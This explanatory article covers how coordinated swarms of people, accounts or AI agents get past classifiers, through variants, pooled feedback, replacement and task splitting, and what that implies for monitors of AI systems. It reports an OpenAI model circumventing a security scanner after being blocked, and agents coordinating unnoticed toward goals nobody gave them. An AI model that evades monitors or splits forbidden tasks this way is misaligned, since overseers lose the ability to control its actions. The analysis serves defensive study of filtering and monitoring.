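# How many coordinated actors get past AI classifiers, and what this means for monitors of AI systems

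## Filters, variants and coordinated groups

In March 2025 Martin Wolf, a columnist at the Financial Times, learned that a forged likeness of him was advertising an investment group on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, took such advertisements down when the newspaper reported them, but the forgery kept reappearing. Wolf recounts in *Playing ‘whack-a-mole’ with Meta over my fraudulent avatars* (The Irish Times, 2025) that 10 fake accounts eventually bought more than 1,700 of these advertisements "with slight variations", which reached over 970,000 users in the European Union alone.

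Each of those advertisements was a *variant*, a slightly changed version of a forbidden item that still serves the same purpose. A filter that checks advertisements one at a time has to recognise each variant separately. Spam filtering, the removal of abusive images and the policing of political influence campaigns face the same problem, because many of their filters also judge one item at a time, while the people they are meant to stop work in groups. AI companies now run related filters on what users ask their models and on what the models write and do, and the models have begun to work in teams of hundreds or thousands.

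### From a score to a decision

A *classifier* is a program that sorts items into allowed and forbidden. It usually computes a score for each item, such as an estimated probability of fraud, and compares the score with a fixed number, the *threshold*. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported from internal documents that Meta set a high threshold and banned advertisers only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. His November 2025 article is reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta let likely scammers who scored lower keep advertising, but charged them higher rates as a penalty.

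A filter's *catch rate* is the share of forbidden items that it stops, and its *false positive rate* is the share of permitted items that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Suppose a platform receives a million advertisements, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. With a threshold of 50%, the filter might have a catch rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It would then stop 9,000 frauds and block 19,800 honest advertisements, so about two-thirds of what it blocked would be honest. With a threshold of 95%, the rates might be 60% and 0.1%. The filter would then block only 990 honest advertisements, but it would let through 4,000 frauds instead of 1,000. Because honest items so outnumber forbidden ones, even a small false positive rate hurts many people, which pushes companies towards high thresholds.

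Financial incentives have the same effect. According to the documents Horwitz described, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, and honest advertisements blocked by mistake counted towards that limit. A Meta spokesman said the figure was not a hard limit.

Meta's moderation of ordinary posts gives a rough indication of what happens when a platform raises its threshold for removal. The company attributed a fall in wrongful removals largely to "requiring more confidence" before it took a post down. Such mistakes halved in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025, according to R Street Institute's *Meta’s bet on decentralized moderation could be working*. Removals for hateful conduct also fell, from 7.4 million in the first quarter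 of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. A higher threshold would produce both declines, but Meta also switched off some faulty automated systems, so the threshold probably doesn't explain all of the change.

Catch rates are harder to establish than removal counts, because someone has to count what the filter missed. *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, published by Indicator, which covers online deception, found 11,336 advertisements on Meta's platforms for websites that use AI to undress real people in photographs. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the advertisements, but by then they had reached millions of users.

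The catch rate also depends on who decides what counts as forbidden. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff judged that only 23% broke the company's rules, according to the Reuters article on the Pulitzer Prizes' site. A filter that applied those rules perfectly would therefore have caught 23% of the police's examples.

### Fingerprints and learned classifiers

Automated tools for finding forbidden content take one of two approaches, according to a report by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies on terrorist material. One is matching, in which the service compares each upload with a list of hashes, which are short fingerprints of images or videos that somebody has already identified as forbidden. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies. A *perceptual hash* stays nearly the same when someone slightly changes the file,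 so it can also find similar copies. The law firm Wiggin explains this distinction in *Ofcom publishes discussion paper on perceptual hashing technology*. Perceptual matching also needs a threshold, since someone has to decide how similar two hashes must be to count as a match.

The other approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples, from which it learns patterns that tend to go with forbidden content. Unlike a list, it can flag an item that nobody has reported before, but its errors are less predictable. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, tested two hate-speech classifiers and reported that performance may vary substantially, with widely used classifiers doing poorly on some datasets (Ofcom, 2024). A catch rate measured on past abuse is therefore an unreliable guide to how much future abuse a classifier will catch.

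The approaches overlap somewhat. Some perceptual hashes, such as Apple's NeuralHash, are produced by a neural network, as Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* describes. Large language models now add a third element. They can read a platform's written policy and reason about the intent behind a post, but they are often too slow and expensive to run on everything. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed these systems and found that services typically use small, fast models for most items and reserve the large ones for doubtful cases. An item that looks clearly innocent to the small model may therefore never reach the large one.

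### Three kinds of swarm

The term *swarm* is used broadly here to mean many people, accounts or AI agents working toward the same forbidden end, with or without a single director. (An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) Research on influence campaigns uses the word more narrowly. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) applies it to groups of collaborating AI agents. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) adds that the agents must keep partly persistent identities or roles, adapt to their surroundings and act with some autonomy, which excludes simple botnets and sets of fake personas directed by people. The broad sense is more useful for studying filters, because 1,700 variants strain a filter whether a person or a program made them.

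Some swarms are crowds of independent people who copy each other's tricks. Nobody is in charge, and most members never meet. Fraudsters discuss their trade in online communities, some of which Meta's staff reviewed in April 2025. The people who re-uploaded the video of the 2019 mosque attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, formed such a crowd for a few days.

From outside, a network of accounts looks like a coordinated group even when one operator controls them all. The 10 accounts that bought the Wolf advertisements appear to have been a small network of this kind. In 2022 Meta found a far larger one, with more than 100,000 accounts that posed as American soldiers in war zones and sent millions of messages a week.

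A coordinated group can also consist of agents running the same AI model. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a legitimate example, in which 1,000 agents running an early version of that Anthropic model wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped. They claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database, and nobody told them how to organise themselves beyond those two roles. Agents can also coordinate toward goals that nobody gave them, and about 1,200 OpenAI agents did so unnoticed in a 2026 incident.

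The members of these groups are more alike than people in a crowd, who differ in skill and temperament, because copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their habits. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that quirks which are harmless in one agent compound into unwanted results across a group.

The categories can overlap. An operator might run a network in which every account is an AI agent, and a crowd might borrow tricks that an operator discovered.

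### Four ways in which numbers help

The simplest advantage is the number of variants a group can try. Each attempt is another chance for the filter to err, and even a small chance of a miss adds up over enough attempts. Making variants used to take labour, but Kath and colleagues note that language models have made it easier to produce unique, personalised abuse at scale. Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* notes that fingerprint lists work well on images already flagged, while AI tools produce increasingly varied new ones.

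Members of a coordinated group can also learn from each other's blocked items, which we can call *shared learning*. Only the sender loses something when an item is blocked, but every member can use what the block reveals about where the filter draws the line. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much a refusal reveals and how quickly members share it. A crowd may take weeks to pass tips along, while agents with a common database need only write one line to it.

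*Replacement* happens when a ban removes an account but the effort continues through new ones. After Meta banned some of the accounts behind the Wolf advertisements, new ones kept appearing. Something similar may have happened on a larger scale in China. Reuters reported that a special enforcement team cut the share of Meta's advertising revenue there that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. By mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%, with new advertising agencies placing the banned material. But Meta had by then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on admitting new agencies, so the episode is stronger evidence that replacements appear when enforcement is relaxed than that they appear whatever the defender does.

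*Splitting* means dividing a forbidden task into parts that each look permissible, then combining the results elsewhere. If a shop limits each customer to two bags of flour, a family of five can queue separately and take home ten. Variants and replacements rely on a filter making mistakes, but splitting can succeed even when the filter judges every part correctly, so scoring each item more accurately would not necessarily help.

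OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a version of this inside the company. A model built to work alone for very long periods got around a security scanner after the scanner had blocked its first attempt. Each step "can look acceptable on its own", the company wrote, while together the steps lead to an outcome it would not have approved. Because this was one model in one session, the whole sequence was available to read. If the steps had been spread over many accounts, someone would first have had to find them.

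To find coordinated groups, a defender needs *linkage*, the ability to tell that separate accounts, requests or agents belong together. Without it, each of an operator's ten accounts starts with a clean record. This matters when blocking depends on the number of flags, as in a rule described in Meta's documents, under which the company blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud. With good linkage, the defender can apply an old account's record to a new one and examine scattered parts together. Linkage is less effective against shared learning, because actors may pass on what they learn through channels the defender never sees.

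Monitors can link items as well as accounts. In a later column, *We have to be able to hold tech platforms accountable for fraud* (2025), Wolf reported that the forged advertisements showing him disappeared after Meta enrolled him in a system that uses facial recognition. The advertisements varied, but they all needed his face. This is only one case, and it came after many complaints from a large newspaper, but it suggests looking for features that every variant needs. Linking can also wrongly connect people, since those who share an office or a payment card are not necessarily conspiring.

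### Where an AI monitor can sit

A *monitor* is a classifier or reviewing model that screens what an AI system is asked, says or does, so that someone can block or investigate it. Who gets access to a model can depend on its monitors. Anthropic sells two versions of one underlying model, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Mythos goes to organisations that apply for access.

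A monitor can check the request before the model acts on it, or check the answer, where it can catch forbidden content that an innocent-looking question drew out. It can also check the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which is sometimes explicit about what the model is trying to do. In the scanner episode at OpenAI, the model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was trying to get around the scanner.

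For agents, actions matter more than words. According to Martin, a classifier in the Fermat experiment checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. A check beforehand can prevent harm but has to be quick. A later review can take longer and use more context, but the harm may already have happened.

The history of an account or session gives the widest view of these. After the scanner episode, OpenAI added a monitor that follows a model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When the company replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. But an account's history covers only that account, so if a swarm is spread over 500 accounts, each history may look unremarkable.

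Companies combine these positions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes an internal system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything worrying to slower reviewers that use more computing power and examine the actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence. The whole system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern, and staff who could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes were to pause the activity. An hour is tolerable for a single agent, but a team the size of the Fermat one does 1,000 agent-hours of work in that time.

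*OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models inside and outside the company, including all internal uses that involve tools. Few spam filters have had the advantage of such broad coverage. A company that runs both the model and the monitor can record every agent's steps and stop all the agents. But the records help against a swarm only if something compares them across agents and accounts, and if a user spreads a task over several companies' models, no single company has all the records.

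It is not yet clear whether monitors of AI systems will fail in the way that filters on open platforms have. That depends on which of the four advantages (more variants, shared learning, replacement and splitting) also work against monitors, and under what conditions.

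## Theory: why many attempts defeat a good filter

A filter that catches 99% of forbidden items lets through the other 1%, which is its *miss rate*. It protects well against someone who tries once. Its protection against a swarm that tries hundreds of times depends mainly on whether the filter's mistakes are independent and whether the swarm needs to succeed once or many times.

### Repeated attempts

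Call the miss rate p, and assume for now that the filter's verdict on one variant tells us nothing about its verdict on the next. The filter stops any one variant with probability 1 − p, so it stops all n variants with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 300, the filter stops every variant only about 5% of the time, so the swarm succeeds about 95% of the time. The swarm's chance of success reaches about 50% after 69 attempts.

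A better filter helps, but a swarm can compensate by trying more often. If the filter catches 99.9% of variants, a swarm that sends 300 still has a 26% chance of getting at least one through. To keep that chance below 5%, the filter could miss no more than about one variant in 5,850. Even then, a swarm that sent 17,600 variants would again have a 95% chance of success.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues derived the same formula for language models that get several attempts at a task. They checked it against data that included repeated attempts to make AI systems comply with 159 harmful requests. For each individual request, the chance of success rose with the number of attempts as the formula predicts. But the average chance across all the requests usually rose much more slowly, because some requests almost never succeeded.

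### When misses cluster

A filter's errors are *correlated* if they tend to occur together, so that if it misses an item once, it will probably miss it again. Suppose a filter always catches 90% of forbidden items, however anyone varies them, and misses variants of the other 10% one time in ten. Its average miss rate is still 1%. But a swarm that sends 300 variants of one item will succeed only about 10% of the time, because it can succeed only if the item is in the vulnerable 10%.

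| Variants of one item | Chance that at least one passes, independent errors | Chance that at least one passes, correlated errors | Average number that pass, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1 |
| 300 | 95% | 10% | 3 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 10 |

The same holds for any spread of miss rates. Because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p, its average over items is never lower than its value at the average p. So if two filters have the same average miss rate, the one whose misses cluster gives a blind swarm less chance of getting a particular item through. (A swarm that learns from its failures isn't blind, and can do better than the formula.)

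This protection is weaker against people who don't mind which item gets through. Someone who would run any profitable scam can abandon one that the filter always catches and try another. In the example, a swarm that tried 29 different items, with many variants of each, would have a 95% chance of trying at least one vulnerable item. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar formula for language models. If F is the share of queries whose risk stays below some danger level, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds that level is 1 − F^n.

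Real items don't fall neatly into two groups. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume instead that each harmful request has its own chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, α and β. They prove that the share of requests that still resist after N attempts is then approximately

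Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × N^(−α)

for large N, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The important parameter is α, which is small when many requests have a success rate near zero. If α is 0.4, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the resistant share by a factor of only 2.5.

One of their simulations uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives an average success rate of 9% per attempt. If every request had that rate, 100 attempts per request would succeed on practically all of them. Because the rate varies between requests, 100 attempts succeed on about 74% of them and 1,000 attempts on about 89%. Correlated errors of this kind slow a swarm down considerably, but unlike in the two-group example, they don't limit the share of requests it can eventually succeed on.

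### Telling the two cases apart

A test that checks one variant of each forbidden item can't show whether errors are correlated. With 2,000 items and a 1% average miss rate, a tester would see about 20 misses whether or not they were. To detect correlation, the tester has to check several variants of each item. With 100 items and 20 variants of each, there would again be about 20 misses, but independent errors would be spread over about 18 items, and the correlated errors in the example over about nine. The test set in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* is suitable for this, with 309 queries and 25 paraphrases of each.

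Twenty variants are too few to distinguish an item the filter always catches from one it misses once in a thousand times. The difference hardly matters over ten attempts but matters a great deal over 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues handle this by counting the items with no observed successes and fitting a curve that places the same number of items below the limit of measurement.

Such extrapolation can work quite well. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simplest method. They also compared two methods of attack on the same model and found that the one that did worse on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. A company that compared safeguards by single attempts could therefore choose the wrong one.

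In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each query would draw out a forbidden answer, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts of the single most dangerous query were too low about a third of the time, and low forecasts give false reassurance.

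These methods assume that future attempts will resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues studied misuse by people who don't adapt, and Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted parameters may change if the requests change. The forecasts are probably best read as estimates of what a swarm could achieve before it adapts.

### One success or many

How many successes an attacker needs depends on the harm. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon may need only one complete answer, and Jones and colleagues stress high-stakes risks for which one failure can be catastrophic. Spammers need to get many messages through. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats one unwanted message in an inbox as relatively insignificant. Its experiments set the penalty for blocking a legitimate message at 10 to 1,000 times the penalty for missing a spam message.

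A 99% catch rate helps far more against harm that grows with each success than against harm that needs only one. Suppose a spammer pays 0.1 cents to send a message and earns 5 cents on average from each one that arrives. The filter cuts average income to 0.05 cents per message sent, which is less than the cost of sending it, so the business fails. Someone who needs only one success has to make 100 attempts on average if the filter's errors are independent, which would cost 10 cents at the same price per attempt.

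Correlated errors affect the two harms differently. For a volume harm such as spam, they don't change the average number of items that pass, n × p, so a spammer who sends messages blindly earns the same on average. But a spammer who discovers a vulnerable item can send only variants of it. In the earlier example, one in ten of those variants passes, so the effective catch rate falls from 99% to 90%. Average income rises to 0.5 cents per message, and spam is profitable again. A defender facing a volume harm therefore needs to know how quickly a swarm can find vulnerable items, as well as the average catch rate.

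Blocked attempts also have some value for the defender, because each is a chance to notice the swarm. Suppose each blocked attempt leads the defender to find and stop the whole group with probability q. If it doesn't, the swarm tries again. With independent errors, the chance that the swarm succeeds before the defender stops it is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

With p = 1% and q = 5%, the swarm's chance of success is about 17%. With q = 0, it eventually succeeds. Banning only the account that made the attempt leaves q at zero if the others carry on, so q depends on linking the accounts to each other. For harms where one success is enough, raising q from zero to 5% helps more than cutting the miss rate p tenfold, because with q still at zero the lower miss rate only makes a patient swarm wait longer.

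### New variants against blocking

When harm grows with exposure, the number of variants in circulation at once is important. If variants get past the filter at a steady rate, the average number in circulation is that rate multiplied by the average time before someone blocks each one. For example, if ten new variants get through every hour and each stays up for an average of six hours, an average of 60 are in circulation. This is known in queueing theory as Little's law.

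The filter's catch rate helps determine how many variants get through each hour. For example, a filter that catches 99% of 1,000 submissions an hour lets through ten. If the defender takes six hours to block each one, about 60 variants are in circulation at any time. If AI tools let the swarm submit 10,000 an hour, 600 would be in circulation. To keep the number at 60, the defender would have to cut the time to blocking to 36 minutes.

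The average time to block a variant has to include the slowest cases. If the defender blocks 95% of variants in six hours but takes 30 days to block the rest, the average is almost 42 hours, and about 417 variants are in circulation instead of 60. Finding the few variants that have stayed up for weeks would then help much more than blocking the ordinary ones in five hours instead of six. Delays this long are plausible, since Meta never removed about 14% of the ads for AI nudifiers that Indicator counted.

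The law also requires blocking to keep pace with arrivals. If reviewers can handle eight variants an hour while ten arrive, the backlog grows by 48 a day for as long as the swarm continues. Reviewers can still keep up if one decision removes many variants at once, as happened when Meta's facial recognition system searched new advertisements for Martin Wolf's face.

### Base rates and the cost of tightening

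A defender can lower the miss rate by lowering the threshold, but false positives then rise. How much this matters depends on the *base rate*, the share of all items that are forbidden. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the consequences for systems that look for break-ins on computer networks. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

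b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d the catch rate and f the false positive rate.

Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 record in 100,000, just 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught 70% of intrusions, 58% would be. But if it raised a false alarm on 1 record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. When forbidden items are this rare, the false alarm rate matters much more than the catch rate.

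This limits how far a filter can be tightened, because someone has to act on the alarms. Axelsson assumed one security officer who could tolerate false alarms up to about half of all alarms. Research on operators of power stations, mills and ships suggested that most would have stopped trusting the device by then. Several of the detectors whose published results Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for his scenario, though the best came close to the required rate.

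The repeated-attempt formula therefore supports making the filter stricter, while the base-rate formula supports making it more lenient. The defender wanted a miss rate of about one in 5,850 against 300 independent attempts, and achieving it would probably mean blocking many honest items that look somewhat suspicious.

The defender could also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is costly when there are false alarms, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Waiting helps most when further signals about the same user arrive, but a swarm spread over many accounts may produce only one or two signals per account.

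### Filtering as a game

The calculations so far mostly treat the miss rate as fixed. Game theory deals with what happens when each side responds to the other.

Dalvi and colleagues were among the first to model filtering in this way. In their game, the adversary loses something for each change it makes to a forbidden item and gains something if the item passes. The filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes. Each side knows the other's gains and losses, and the adversary knows the filter exactly. They prove that a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own, always exists in a restricted version of the game, where each possible change either loses the adversary one unit or is impossible. They left open whether equilibria exist more generally.

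Most of the paper concerns a simpler sequence in which each side moves once. The adversary changes its spam with the least effort needed to beat an ordinary filter, and the owner then deploys a filter designed for those changes. For each incoming message, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the adversary would have turned into that message. In a test on 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the adversary moved and all 481 afterwards. The new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter had blocked two.

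That result is probably the best such a filter could achieve, because it was designed with knowledge of how the adversary would behave. In a harder simulation that permitted a different set of changes, the aware filter missed 164. When the researchers continued the game over many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two values, because each newly trained filter lost what the previous one had learned about signs that the adversary had temporarily stopped using.

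In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the adversary knows the filter. Their adversary can only submit items and see whether the filter blocks them. It starts with one blocked item and one allowed item, it knows how much less useful each change would make an item to it, and the filter stays the same throughout. The adversary needs to find only one allowed item that is almost as useful to it as any allowed item could be, so it doesn't have to map the whole boundary between allowed and blocked items.

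They prove that this is feasible against *linear* classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so it stays manageable for larger filters. When features can take any numerical value, the adversary can get as close as it likes to the smallest change that gets an item past the filter. When features are either present or absent and all changes count equally, it can find a passing item that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. Some other classifiers are much harder to probe and may require a search through exponentially many possibilities. The proofs don't cover the neural networks behind most current AI monitors.

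In simulations with two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on how many features the adversary considered. The method failed to get started in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. In more than half of the runs where it worked, it found an item whose cost was within 17% of the minimum. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and thought a specialised one would need far fewer queries.

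*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) examines how well a defender can do without any secrecy. The defender publishes a classifier, and the people it judges then change their features if the benefit exceeds the cost. The defender knows this cost. In the paper's example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, which correlates with success only until parents start buying books to get their children in.

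The solution is to raise the threshold by as much as people will raise their scores to pass. If the school wants families with at least 50 books, and parents will buy up to 20 more, it should require 70, which families with 50 can reach but families with 49 can't. Hardt and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind is optimal when costs are *separable*, which roughly means that each state has a cost and moving from one to another costs the difference. The defender can then learn a nearly optimal threshold efficiently from labelled examples. For general costs, they prove that even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

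The school example also shows a drawback of this approach, since families that already qualified now have to buy 20 books. For a filter, though, the result suggests relying on features that are hard for a swarm to change and easy for honest users to satisfy. For example, a spam message that needs a link to malware is useless without the link. In a test on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, the strategic classifier beat a standard one when there was even a small amount of gaming, including when the researchers gave it a partly wrong estimate of how hard the features were to change.

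In the basic model, everyone benefits equally from passing, which may not be true of a crowd. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the model to people who value the outcome differently.

### Does secrecy help?

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because information can leak and outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) later showed that hiding a classifier can even increase the defender's prediction error. The paper calls this extra error the "price of opacity" and gives a condition under which it is positive.

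*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, the defender's mistakes increase by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly people forget old classifiers, or by a factor that depends on how many different sets of original features can be changed to look the same. With γ at 0.9, the first factor is 10. This is partly because people who guess the classifier wrongly may change their features when the true one would have given them no reason to, which makes the features less informative.

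These results apply most clearly to settings such as lending and college admissions, where nearly everyone tries to meet the standard. Most honest users of email or an AI model never think about the filter, so hiding it misleads fewer of them. Secrecy probably still helps defend such services, but Lowd and Meek's results suggest that it helps only until attackers have sent the filter enough queries.

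### What pooled feedback adds

A swarm can divide those queries among its members. The smallest median in the Hotmail simulations was 9,000 queries. If a service allowed each account 100 queries a day, one account would need 90 days and would look unusual throughout. Three hundred accounts would need only 30 queries each, which they could send in about seven hours. The swarm would actually save less time than this, because some queries depend on the answers to earlier ones and have to wait. But a per-account limit no longer limits what the group can learn, unless the defender can link the accounts.

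Pooling also spreads the effort of learning how to get past the filter. Spending 9,000 queries to get one message through isn't worthwhile for an individual, but a group that shares the result can use it for every message until the filter changes. The benefit of sharing among copies of one AI model depends partly on how similar their mistakes are.

Defenders can respond by making their decisions partly random. If borderline items pass 45% or 55% of the time instead of never or always, an attacker learns little from a single answer. Telling those two rates apart with 95% confidence takes about 270 queries. Lowd and Meek left open how well their results would hold up against this randomness.

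Randomness is dangerous where one success is enough, however, because it can make correlated errors independent. The filter that never misses 90% of items could instead decide at random, giving every variant of every item a 1% chance of passing. Its average miss rate would stay the same, but the chance that at least one of 300 variants of an item passes would rise from 10% to 95%. It is safer to use randomness only to add scrutiny, for example by sending a random sample of the items that pass to a slower, more thorough reviewer. The defender can also keep the random choice the same for closely related items, so that trying again doesn't produce a new one.

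Delaying feedback slows step-by-step learning. If a swarm needs 20 rounds of questions, each based on the last round's answers, a one-day delay turns minutes into 20 days. The delay does nothing against a swarm that sends 300 guesses at once and needs only one to work. The defender should block the item immediately and delay only the notice, because delaying the block would leave more variants in circulation. Honest users then wait longer to learn of mistaken blocks and appeal them. Feedback is harder to delay for an AI model that answers questions, because the answer itself usually shows whether the request succeeded.

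The more often the defender retrains the filter, the less time attackers have to use what they learn about it. In the example above, attackers with 30 accounts would need three days to complete 9,000 queries. Weekly retraining would leave them four days to exploit what they had learned, and with daily retraining they would never finish. With 300 accounts, they would have about 17 hours even if the filter were retrained daily. This assumes that each new filter makes old knowledge worthless, which Lowd and Meek also left as an open question. A new filter trained on nearly the same data may well keep most of the old weaknesses.

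Retraining also needs fresh labelled examples, which are expensive, and nobody has yet labelled the variants that the filter missed. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a way to reduce the expense. A group of classifiers detects when its performance may be slipping and retrains itself without human help, which significantly reduced the number of retrainings in an experiment on spam blogs. The oscillation that Dalvi and colleagues observed is a reason to keep old examples in the training data, so that a swarm can't return to a method that the filter no longer detects.

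## The record from email spam

The first recorded complaint about spam dates from 1978, so filters have probably faced coordinated actors for longer in email than in any other medium. Researchers have measured both how much spam the filters stop and how much money the rest earns. Early filters looked for particular words, and later ones weighed all the words in a message. Once spammers could vary their wording automatically, defenders relied more on what the variants had in common, such as the computers that sent them and the banks that took the payments.

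### Keyword rules and misspellings

Early filters followed hand-written rules, such as rejecting any message with a certain phrase in the subject line. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules. He reports in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

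Spammers can get around a filter rule based on one word by misspelling it. Brian Hayes describes a count of the ways to spell "Viagra" in *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007). Replacing letters with similar-looking characters gives 62,424 spellings. The web author Rob Cockerham calculated a total of 600,426,974,379,824,381,952 by also allowing any of 192 characters in each of seven positions around the letters. Hayes objected that people couldn't read most of these spellings, but he thought at least a million readable ones remained.

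Spammers used very few of the possible spellings. Hayes read about 10,000 spam messages and found 113 spellings, then searched for those spellings in the 88,324 spam messages he received over three years. The correct spellings were by far the most common. One misspelling appeared more than 400 times, and only a few appeared just once. Spammers often seemed to reuse a spelling for several months, and Hayes inferred that a few people sent most of these messages. His own filter caught nearly all of the messages, however the word was spelled.

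This evidence comes from only one man's mail, but it suggests that the number of possible variants is a poor predictor of how hard spam is to filter. The number that spammers actually use matters more, as does whether each new variant is harder for the filter to recognise than the last.

### Weighing every word

Graham gave up on handwritten rules and let a program find the telling words itself. He gave it about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. For each word, the program estimated the probability that a message containing it was spam. When a new message arrived, the program took the 15 words whose probabilities were furthest from 50% and combined them. For two words with probabilities a and b, the combined probability is

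ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If the two probabilities are 97% and 99%, the combined probability is 99.97%. Graham treated a message as spam if its combined probability was above 90%. The filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. These filters are called *Bayesian* because the formula comes from Bayes' theorem.

Misspellings can help a Bayesian filter catch spam. Legitimate email rarely contains words with a digit in the middle, so once the filter has seen a few examples of such a misspelling, it counts the misspelling as stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling.

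Graham measured these rates with a filter trained and tested on his own mail, and he recommended that every user have a personal filter. One spam message got past his because it happened to contain words from his work as a programmer. He thought it probably wouldn't have got past the filter of someone in another field. If filters differ in this way, a spammer who finds a message that passes one of them can't count on it passing the others.

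A filter trained on general spam can fail badly when the vocabulary is new. In *Botnet Judo*, Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) trained the Bayesian part of SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, on more than 1,000 recent spam messages and a collection of legitimate mail from 2003. They then tested it on 5,180 messages from a single spam operation. It scored 96% of them 0 out of 100, meaning "not spam", and none above 50, because its training data lacked the words needed to identify them. This was a brief test with little training data, so it doesn't show how well a large mail provider's filter would have done.

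### Padding with innocent words

Innocent words lower a message's score in a Bayesian filter, so spammers began adding them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested this tactic against two kinds of filter trained on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Without feedback from the filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either kind. With feedback, 30 words were enough.

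Finding the most effective word lists required feedback on more than 60,000 test messages. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who wanted to get 10 million messages past a filter, but if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 might be too many. A single filter that covers all of a large provider's accounts is therefore a more rewarding target than a collection of small, varied filters.

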